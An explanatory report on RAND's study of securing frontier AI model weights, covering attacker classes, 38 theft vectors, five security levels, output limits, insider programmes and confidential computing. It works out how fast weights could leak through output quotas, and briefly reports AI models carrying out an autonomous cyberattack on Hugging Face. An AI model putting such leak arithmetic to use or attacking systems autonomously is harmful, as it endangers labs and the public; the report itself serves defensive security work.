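# Sella Nevo's recommendations for securing frontier AI labs: the RAND playbook on model weights

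## The RAND study and the thefts it is meant to prevent

A trained AI model such as GPT-4 or Claude consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They fit in a file that can be terabytes in size, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's consent. In May 2024 RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a long study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues on how someone might steal such a file and what would stop them.

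According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), lead author Sella Nevo is an information security specialist who came to RAND from Google, where he led a team that applied machine learning to flood forecasting and other humanitarian problems. When the study came out, he directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND now lists him as founding director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Four of his five co-authors also worked at RAND; the fifth, Dan Lahav, was at the security company Pattern Labs.

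The team's 2023 interim report listed about 40 ways to get at the weights, and the final version lists 38. RAND called the findings a "playbook" for AI companies when it announced the full study in its newsletter. Nevo and colleagues also used the word in the title of a short research brief, *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Why the weights

An AI company's secrets also include its training data, its source code and the design of its models. Nevo and his co-authors single out the weights because of their value to a thief and because a defender can realistically guard them.

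Stealing a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of developing it, because the weights are the end product of that spending. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. To run the stolen model, a thief would need only two more things. One is the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. The other is computing power, which Nevo and colleagues estimate would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words, a thousand of which make about 750 words). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief would also be free of the developer's monitoring and usage rules, and could remove any safeguards trained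 into the model.

The second reason is that weights are more practical to protect than architectures or training data. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and they can leave with it in their heads. Much training data comes from public sources. Weights are so large that copying them is slow and easier to notice, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. A researcher can query or fine-tune a model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up that Nevo co-wrote, points out that the techniques behind a model, by contrast, generally have no single digital form to lock away, and that a short conversation can be enough to reveal some of them.

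Companies can't simply put the weights on a disconnected machine, because they sell access to these models over the internet around the clock. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk that drew on the study, Lahav contrasted the labs with a nuclear program, which can build its centrifuges at an isolated site. The labs are more or less startups, and their product has to be reachable from anywhere.

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nevo and colleagues do count one irreversible leak of a top model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts doesn't show that none has happened, since copying a file leaves the original in place. In discussing the study, the trade publication SecurityWeek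 noted that a capable intruder could take the weights without anyone knowing.

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, from December 2023, reported that Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, spent almost half his time protecting the file. Some people doubted that it deserved this much attention. A Stanford policy brief quoted in the article said the important question was how much risk freely available weights add to what closed models and older technologies already allow, and described the evidence of added risk as "quite limited". William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late anyway, because open models were catching up.

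This objection is strong for any model with a freely downloadable equal. Nevo and his colleagues more or less accept it, since they exclude models whose weights are already public and decline to say which of the others need protecting. The case for heavy security therefore depends on closed models that are both more capable than the open ones and dangerous if misused. In 2023, that was mainly a claim about future models. Nevo told VentureBeat that he wasn't worried about the models of the day, but found it "eminently plausible" that within two years models would matter significantly for national security, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

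The general claim looks right if we allow a few extra months. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models carried out an autonomous cyberattack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had been extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). His biological example had still only partly come true in July 2026, when Nevo told RAND that its evaluations showed models "getting closer" to synthesizing pathogens on their own.

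### Where the estimates come from

The study is a structured collection of expert opinion, supported by a literature review. The authors interviewed 32 people according to the methods chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Fourteen were staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the information security industry and two experts on insider threats.

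The RAND study lists attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, drawn from the literature and interviews. A vector qualified if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, it could still qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of them said they knew of real cases that had never become public.

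The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for different kinds of attacker. They gave first estimates, commented on the authors' tentative scores, and argued about them in person at workshops. The published numbers are rounded. The authors describe them as a conceptual "center of mass"; they aren't strict averages, because some experts answered in words or ranges. The authors excluded any opinion that the evidence flatly contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done.

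This is a reasonable way to study a field where the best evidence is secret, but it has limits. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a given score may rest on a few people's views. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which outsiders can't confirm from published sources. If they are right, the public record understates the danger, and *Securing AI Model Weights* warns that its scores may be too low for this reason.

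### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources behind a single operation. This avoids arguments about particular countries or gangs.

| Class | Typical operations | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
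| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
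| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes mark points along a continuum, and each can do everything the one below it can. OC3 is unusual because it includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled senior researchers. The researchers have far less money and hacking skill but already have access to sensitive systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups the two together because defending against either costs about the same.

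The budgets can mislead when applied to states. An intelligence agency has usually paid for its tools and access years earlier, so one more operation costs it far less than the same attack would cost someone starting from nothing. "Securing AI Model Weights" also estimates that the top cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, which makes such operations fairly routine.

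### The 38 vectors and their scores

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four are the ordinary business of computer security:

- running unauthorized code on a company's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around it, for example by finding a forgotten and less protected copy of the weights

A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI, such as hidden tampering with machine-learning software. The remaining four are eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Physical intrusion is the largest category, with seven attack vectors ranging from a planted portable device to a military takeover.

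Most of these kinds of attack have happened before. The cases that Nevo and colleagues collect include a phishing campaign that reached trade secrets at Google and spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. In most cases, weakness to one attack vector is enough to compromise an organization. Spending on one category of security doesn't make up for a weakness in another, so excellent software security does little to protect against an employee who takes a bribe.

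Each vector gets a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for one operation against an average technology company with only commonplace defenses. If the vector involves defeating a particular defense, the authors assume the company has it. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to carry out the attack, given the cost and the risk.

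An amateur has at most a 20 percent chance (a score of 1) of finding and exploiting a single zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. The chance is 20 to 40 percent for a lone professional (2), 60 to 80 percent for a criminal syndicate (4), and above 80 percent for either class of state operation (5).

These are the odds that a single attempt at one step succeeds, which can differ from the odds of losing the weights. A theft may need several steps, and three steps at 70 percent each, if they are independent, all succeed only about a third of the time. Repetition helps the attacker, since five independent attempts at 30 percent each give an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

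Some attack vectors score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher only for states. *Securing AI Model Weights* counts eight of these and treats them as attacks that companies used to ordinary criminals may never have planned for. Nine rows in its table fit, however. The extra one may be military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. The others include armed break-ins, reading the signals that equipment leaks as it runs, and getting an agent hired, which scores 1 for criminal syndicates (OC3), 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

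The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about conventional hacking than about physical, supply chain and human attacks. The scores are therefore less reliable for the attackers that make the study distinctive than for those a company's security team already has experience with. For the AI-specific vectors, the experts mostly agreed that nobody knew what the scores should be. One of these vectors is distillation, in which someone imitates an existing model by training a new one on its answers, without needing access to its weights. Distillation scored only a 2 for OC3 and OC4 in 2024, with a note that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. That score now looks low, given that the September 2026 warning was about this method.

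### Five levels of defense

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, one at SL2 most opportunistic efforts by professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state groups. SL5 is described more cautiously, as a level at which protection "could plausibly be claimed" against most of the strongest states' highest-priority attacks.

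"Securing AI Model Weights" gives a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures estimated to be the minimum for reaching it. The scores help determine where each measure first appears. A measure against a given vector enters at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for it, so defenses against a single zero-day begin at SL2, and defenses against a planted employee at SL4. The authors then adjusted the lists repeatedly with the experts, partly so that defenses would overlap in case one failed. RAND now describes the work as having "set a standard" that many frontier labs use, although the authors had written that the levels were not meant to be a standard.

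Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it, and costs rise steeply with each level. *Securing AI Model Weights* generally advises a company to get one level working properly before paying for the next. If a company has to climb several levels within a few years, however, the report recommends starting early on whatever takes longest to build.

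## What labs are asked to do within about a year

The five benchmarks contain 167 security measures, by the count Nevo gave in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. From these, RAND (2024) picks out eight urgent priorities for frontier labs:

- write a security plan around a comprehensive threat model, focused on theft of the weights and unauthorized access to them
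- gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems with access controls
- cut the number of people authorized to access the weights
- harden the interfaces to the model, so that nobody can extract the weights through them
- set up insider threat programs
- invest in defense-in-depth, meaning several layers of security in case some fail
- hire outside red teams that realistically imitate the relevant attackers
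- adopt confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them

RAND considers all eight measures critical, and in 2024 it found that the labs had not yet fully implemented them. It says a lab that prioritizes them could feasibly implement "most" within about a year, but that confidential computing is harder to implement than the rest.

The details of the other seven are mostly in the benchmark for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A lab could do all seven and still fall short of SL3, which has many other requirements.

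A threat model describes who might attack and how. A lab's threat model has to cover training, research on finished models, the company's own use of them, the public service, and any copies that customers run on their own premises. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the lab has to assume that the attacker has some advantage it didn't expect, such as a job at the company, a zero-day, or more time spent studying the system than its developers spent. The main response is to reduce the parts of the system that can be attacked. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and finding a particular bug is just a detail.

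For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one member should have hands-on experience with state-level attackers.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A single forgotten copy of the weights can defeat every other precaution. At SL2, the weights must stay on servers and off laptops, but researchers may still make untracked copies, as long as the lab prevents or searches for any that break its security rules. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't freely make more copies. The machines that hold the weights don't run less secure software or serve other organizations, which rules out ordinary shared cloud servers.

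When a lab needs another full copy of the weights, for example to open a new data center, RAND recommends that several people approve that specific copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

Nevo said in the Rodriguez and Harris interview that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously. He argued against such wide access with a rough estimate. If 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that any given one wouldn't steal them, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

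The estimate treats the employees as independent and depends heavily on the 98 percent figure, which is a guess. At 99.9 percent, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 percent. At 98 percent with 300 people, a leak would be almost certain, yet no theft of a leading model had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. Unless thefts went unnoticed, Nevo's figure was probably too pessimistic for the staff of 2024. His broader point doesn't depend on that figure, since each additional person with full access adds some risk and a more valuable model justifies a larger bribe.

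RAND suggests letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, up to 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Outside services would get no access, and employees would have to renew their permissions periodically. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut these numbers.

At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. RAND stresses that there must be no way to bypass this rule, such as a button that forces a change through or a route to the files that avoids the usual tools. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, even if this causes a significant delay.

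Theft is less likely if copying the weights requires more than one person. If each person is 98 percent likely to be trustworthy, to use Nevo's figure, then a group of 20 people who can each copy the weights alone has a one-in-three chance of including someone willing to steal them. The chance that at least two are willing is only about 6 percent, and those two would still have to find each other.

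### Using the weights without being able to take them

Model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers (who study what happens inside a model) all need the weights in some form, so strict limits on access get in the way of their work. Nevo recommends restricting what they can do with their access. Chatbot users use a model's weights only by sending text and getting text back, and at SL3 the lab's own staff face a similar restriction. Even authorized users can't read the weights file directly, and the lab places every copy behind at least one approved type of interface. RAND offers three interface designs, which a lab's security team may reject or add to.

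The most restrictive design lets staff run only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function can take text and return the model's output tokens. Fine-tuning requires more access, so RAND suggests two more functions for trusted researchers. One runs the model forward, taking embedding vectors (the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model) and returning the final layer's results. The other runs the calculation backward, as training does, taking gradients for the final layer, which indicate how the results should change, and returning the gradients for the inputs.

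The reviewers have to check whether a function could leak the weights indirectly, as well as whether it copies the file. If a function returns a single weight, a short program can call it for each position in the model until it has them all. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors in training) and see the result, because an engineer could write a formula whose result reveals the weights.

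Research often needs more freedom than this, so the second design lets researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much the server sends back. Nevo explained in the Rodriguez and Harris interview that the limit has to cover all output, because a thief could disguise the weights as the result of a calculation. He suggested about 100 bits per second, arguing that people can't take in information any faster. A chart sent as an image would use too much of this, but the server could send only the data, and the researcher's computer could draw the chart.

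RAND proposes an isolated room for work that requires reading large parts of the weights. The computers inside have no outside network connection, and the lab disables their USB ports and Bluetooth. Researchers can do whatever they want with the weights there, but guards make sure no storage device goes in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to expand. RAND also thinks it may become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

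Past thefts suggest that labs should guard against people carrying material out of the building as carefully as they guard the network. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department. The method was on public record for 45 of them. Seventeen carried the material out in a briefcase, gym bag or similar, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten used email or fax. Another ten memorized it, which isn't possible with a terabyte of model weights. The study's introduction mentions Harold Martin, a contractor who allegedly took 50 terabytes over two decades, enough for dozens of large models.

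The Defense Department never adopted a 1985 proposal to make all bags subject to search. Jaros and colleagues presume this was impractical because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon every day, whereas searching 50 researchers at one door would be much easier.

Many tools researchers already use, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give full access to the weights and so fit none of the three designs. A lab would have to replace them, modify them or move them into the isolated room. This makes hardening interfaces one of the more difficult items to finish within a year.

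### How much an output limit lets through

RAND suggests, as an example, an output limit of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. It also describes two ways to apply a limit but doesn't calculate how much output each would allow over time. This report's calculations apply RAND's example rates to a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model.

A server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour lets out about 3.5 gigabytes in a year, or 0.35 percent of the model, which is below the 1 percent cap.

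The alternative is to give each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and fix the number of accounts, for example at 50. One account can take out 12 gigabytes a year, which slightly exceeds the cap. All 50 together can take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times the cap and enough to take out the whole model in 20 months.

Under the quota, one dishonest researcher would therefore need 83 years to copy the full weights, but an intruder who controls many accounts at once could do it much faster. A cap on the server's total output would solve this, but a cap of 1 percent of the weights a year, shared among 50 people, would leave each with only about 17 megabytes a month. Without one, the lab relies on attackers never controlling more than a few accounts, or on its monitoring detecting many accounts using their full quotas.

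A thief may not need the whole file. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit number but still work reasonably well with 4-bit weights, which reduce the file to a quarter of its size. Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model handle any given piece of text. RAND warns that a fraction of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how long a thief would need at each rate.

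| What the thief takes | Size | Server at 400 KB an hour | One account at 1 GB a month | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1,000 GB | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of a 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 5 years | 5 weeks |

Because thieves may find further shortcuts, RAND advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less. With a tenfold margin, the 1 percent cap for this model is 1 gigabyte a year, and the server at 400 kilobytes an hour would send more than three times that.

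Even a tenfold margin looks thin, because a quarter of a 4-bit copy is 16 times smaller than the original. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo gave the example of one expert out of eight, also at 4 bits, which is 32 times smaller. Stealing that would still take about nine years through the slow server, but less than three weeks through the 50 accounts.

Output limits work only because the models are so large. If a 10-gigabyte model became dangerous, a single researcher could take all of it in ten months without exceeding the quota. RAND accepts that the approach may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

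### Employees who might steal

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and warrant serious effort, though they disagreed about many other threats. At SL3, the lab runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It teaches staff to recognize and report suspicious behavior. It also tells them it monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute tampering, even if it results from negligence. Having employees sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance.

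The study by Jaros and colleagues supports repeated screening. Only nine of the 83 offenders appear to have sought a particular job to steal, and most became a threat after they were hired. For 20 offenders, a setback at work such as a demotion contributed to the decision. Money was the most common motive, but it seemed to come from greed more than debt, so checks on employees' finances could miss many of them.

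RAND uses the same study to argue for training people to report concerning behavior. It says that people had noticed such behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the convicted cases (32 of 83), though they weren't necessarily colleagues. Someone reported it in 23 of those 32 cases. In the other nine, or 11 percent of the total, there is no evidence of a report. Better reporting alone would therefore have added less than the 40 percent figure suggests, although training might also help people notice more or speak up sooner.

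The 83 cases come only from the Defense Department and public records, and Jaros and colleagues caution that they may not generalize to private companies. The study also has no comparison group of honest employees, so it can't show how many innocent people behave in the same "concerning" ways. A lab would need to know that before acting on every report.

Many of the Defense Department's offenders were active for years, which gave others time to notice. But a thief who can copy the weights freely needs to succeed only once. Output limits make an insider threat program more useful because they force a thief to keep going for months or years while the lab screens and monitors its staff.

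### Independent layers and hired attackers

Any of these defenses can fail, so SL3 calls for two independent security layers. RAND defines such a layer as one that the lab believes would still hold if attackers had completely undermined the others. Two firewalls that share an administrator's password wouldn't qualify, since anyone who stole the password could switch off both. If two layers each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if the failures are independent, but it could be close to 10 percent if the layers share a weakness.

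Testers examine each layer separately, and the lab treats the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system, even if the other would have stopped the attack. The rule is demanding, but it makes sense when attackers may have a zero-day for one of the layers. Without it, a lab could go years with only one working layer and not know it.

To find such failures, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite outside red team in addition to continuous testing by the lab's own staff. The lab gives the team its system designs and code, and employee credentials to test what an insider could do. The team can request any other access that would help it test a different part of the system. The team pays special attention to the interface to the weights and the system that checks users' identities.

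In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo said there is no good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure. One badly written line of code can undo all the other protections, and the best way to find that line is to have talented people try to break in. He also warned that a weak test can do harm by making a lab feel safe. A team that spends 30 minutes on a system learns very little about what a determined attacker could do over several years.

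A lab can afford to hire a team of testers as large as the ten-person operations that SL3 is meant to stop. It couldn't match the largest state operations, so Nevo suggested giving the testers advantages to make up the difference. They might start with stolen credentials and a description of the defenses, which would save them months of work. They might also get three cards, each of which lets them treat a system they couldn't break into as breached and continue from there, since a state with a stock of zero-days might have broken into it.

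## Measures against state attackers, and the part of government

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could protect a model from the most capable states if the model interacts with the internet. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not enough to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop those states' top-priority operations.

A model that serves the public has to accept input from strangers and send answers back. Any software or hardware along that route may contain a flaw, and RAND expects the strongest attackers to have many zero-days, along with methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge. Installing updates promptly doesn't help against these. Companies would also struggle to match the scale of state operations. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Organizations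 that spent heavily on security have still suffered severe breaches, including US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program.

From SL4 upward, RAND recommends that labs not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and that they use specialized hardware to enforce the most important protections. This may mean changing how companies set up their data centers, which is slow. RAND suggested that developing and deploying the missing measures might take "e.g., five years", as an illustration rather than a worked-out schedule. Counting from May 2024, that would mean 2029 if the work began at once. RAND thought it unclear whether labs would do the work unless someone pressed them to.

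### Confidential computing

A lab can encrypt its weights on disk and in transit over a network, but to run the model, a chip normally has to decrypt them into memory, where an administrator or an intruder who controls the machine can read them. Confidential computing protects the weights in memory with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read.

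The term covers many designs, so RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights:

- the TEE resists physical attacks
- the key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and exists nowhere else
- the TEE runs only signed code that the lab has specified and audited in advance

A user's question goes into the TEE, where the approved code decrypts the weights with the key, runs the model and sends back the answer. The code can't send out the weights, the key, or anything else except the model's output.

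Each condition blocks a way around the other two. Without physical protection, someone inside the data center could attack the chip directly. If a second copy of the key existed, a thief could take it along with the encrypted file. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so no realistic output limit would prevent its theft. And if the TEE accepted any program, its operator could write one that prints the weights.

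The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step, and RAND thought it feasible in the near term. But in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use on GPUs, the chips that run most large models, and the SL4 benchmark requires it only "when available". The GPU versions of the time also lacked the required protection against physical attacks. They would have defended a lab against remote intruders and its own administrators, but not against a spy with physical access to the machines.

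### From SL3 to SL5

SL4 and SL5 tighten many of the SL3 measures. The table compares some of RAND's requirements.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Data allowed out | For example, under 1% of the weights' size a year through one type of research interface | For example, 5% a year across all connections | 50 GB a month from an isolated network |
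| Physical access | Two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints | Nobody can get in alone or in a pair without further approval | Armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone |
| Hardware suppliers | Reputable companies that the lab has reviewed | Audits of the source code in all devices | In-house hardware, or suppliers that a highly reliable source recommends |

The SL4 output limit has to be physical, such as a cable that can't carry much data, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. Specialized chips that can't run arbitrary programs handle every connection to the outside. RAND offers 5 percent only as an example and wants more research on the right figure.

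It would be very hard to run a public service within that limit. For a 1-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is roughly 260 words of plain text a second across all users. At 25 words a second per user, the model could serve about ten people at a time, or perhaps a few times more with compression.

RAND allows several protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights. If each had its own 5 percent limit, a lab could serve more customers by adding systems, but in a year 20 of them could together send out as much data as the whole model contains. Five would be enough to send out a 4-bit copy. An attacker who found a way into one system could probably get into others built the same way.

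At SL5, training and most research that needs direct access to the weights move to a completely isolated network. Its limit of 50 gigabytes a month is surprisingly loose, since the yearly total of 600 gigabytes is 12 times what the 5 percent rule would allow for a 1-terabyte model. The two limits are equal only for a 12-terabyte model.

The SL5 limit on data leaving the network relies more on human review than on the amount of data allowed out. Transfers are rare, and several people have to review and approve each one. The data travels on encrypted media, such as optical discs, that each hold at most a hundredth of the weights, so a thief would need to get at least 25 of them past the reviewers to take a 4-bit copy. This is a real obstacle, but a fixed limit in gigabytes still makes little sense when models differ so much in size.

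If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of defeating each independent layer of security, the chance of defeating all of them is 25 percent with two layers, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. RAND leaves the choice of layers to the lab. Finding eight with no shared weakness may be harder than building any one of them.

Some other measures only make sense against an intelligence agency. At SL4, any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. People with direct access to the weights must go through a program comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons.

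The lab also vets its investors. A state could buy a stake through a company that looks harmless and push for a partnership that gives another institution access to the lab's systems. RAND's experts scored this kind of leverage at 1 for attackers up to criminal syndicates, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

SL5 adds physical protection for senior staff to make them harder to threaten or extort. Inspectors regularly check the isolated machines for drill holes and replaced cables, perhaps every week. The model's response time must not depend on the values of its weights, because an attacker could learn something from the differences.

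### A vault for a running model

RAND recommends developing a device for AI models similar to a hardware security module (HSM). Certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites, keep their most important keys in HSMs, which sign data on request but don't release the key. In the proposed device, the weights themselves, and not only their decryption key, would exist solely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) in a tamperproof case. The hardware would allow the device only to answer queries and do limited fine-tuning.

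RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals, because no individual or group could reach the weights in any other way. It expects every SL5 model in regular use, by customers or the lab's own staff, to run on such devices. If the lab can't train the model inside them, staff would load the finished weights onto them within the isolated network. The devices would then be the only storage allowed to carry the weights out of that network.

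In 2024, RAND knew of no device of this kind. A frontier model takes up terabytes, runs on many chips that have to exchange data quickly, and keeps changing as its developers work on it, while a cryptographic key takes up a few kilobytes at most and does a simple, fixed job. The open questions include whether devices may copy weights to one another, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers or its training gradients.

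Some of these look like research problems, although RAND says it avoided solutions that need novel research or might not be feasible. The specification is also unfinished. It requires a case that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that US standard for cryptographic devices has only four levels. The five-year estimate is therefore least certain for the device that a public service would depend on most. Even a perfect device wouldn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

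### Security before the product

At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, including a veto over commercially important product decisions. The team would grow to about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state attackers. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they rely on so much outside code, so the lab would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own.

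At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running. If a fault in the isolated network takes the product offline, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the cause. If someone loses the key to a copy of the weights, that copy is permanently lost, because any way of recovering the key would also be a way of stealing it.

Protecting a lab's ideas would restrict daily work even more. A state that can't steal the weights might steal the techniques and train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied these "algorithmic insights", note their value. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

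Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and five "insight security levels" for the same five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence and careless staff as highly feasible routes for all five classes, including amateurs. In the 2024 study, bribery scored only 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. The difference makes sense because an employee can accidentally reveal an idea at a conference.

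The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalization, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people or places hold all the information. At the top two levels, this could involve isolated facilities with shielding against leaked signals, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A lab doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights equally, and they give the example of a lab with level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its insights. That seems a sensible compromise for now, because researchers who can't discuss their work will probably make slower progress.

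### What the studies ask of government

The 2024 study makes no recommendations to government. RAND says that governments and the wider research community could do more to protect models, but puts this outside the study's scope. The last part of Nevo's shorter brief is about how "stakeholders" can use the work. The full study is meant for security teams, who can use it to update their plans, and policymakers, who can use it to discuss security with the labs in common terms. For example, an official can ask whether a lab has reached SL3 instead of whether its security is "strong".

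RAND does say that reaching SL5 will likely require help from the national security community. The benchmarks suggest what this help could be:

- counterintelligence support for vetting and protecting staff
- advice on making hardware tamperproof
- a short list of trusted hardware suppliers
- software that security agencies have written or recommended
- the full specifications for protecting top secret material, which SL5 systems have to match

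This help requires a lab to trust its own government. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate at home. A lab that takes software and hardware advice from a security agency gives that agency an unusually good chance to get into its systems. The study doesn't resolve this problem, and a lab may be unable to reach SL5 without accepting some of the risk.

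*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question that the earlier RAND study left out. Nevo advised on the research but isn't an author. The team examined US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and compared four governance approaches.

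| Approach | How it works | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress creates a regulator for developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers must meet standards to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies its members | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Labs choose their own practices, and agencies share intelligence and expertise | Low | Low |

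The case for mandatory rules is that the public would bear much of the harm from a theft, while the lab pays for preventing it. A lab that slows down for security may also fall behind one that doesn't. The case against them is that labs already have commercial reasons to protect their models, and strict rules could shut out small companies or help competitors in China. Mitch and colleagues leave the question open and think the answer depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect the models to be.

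The voluntary options look weak for stopping state attackers. SL4 and SL5 are expensive and make the product worse, so few labs will want to adopt them while their rivals don't. Industry bodies may not solve this alone. Mitch and colleagues found that even the industry-run regimes for electricity and payment cards depended on powers authorized by government. Voluntary cooperation is still useful because it could give labs access to government hackers for testing and to official programs for vetting staff, though a mandatory regime could offer the same help.

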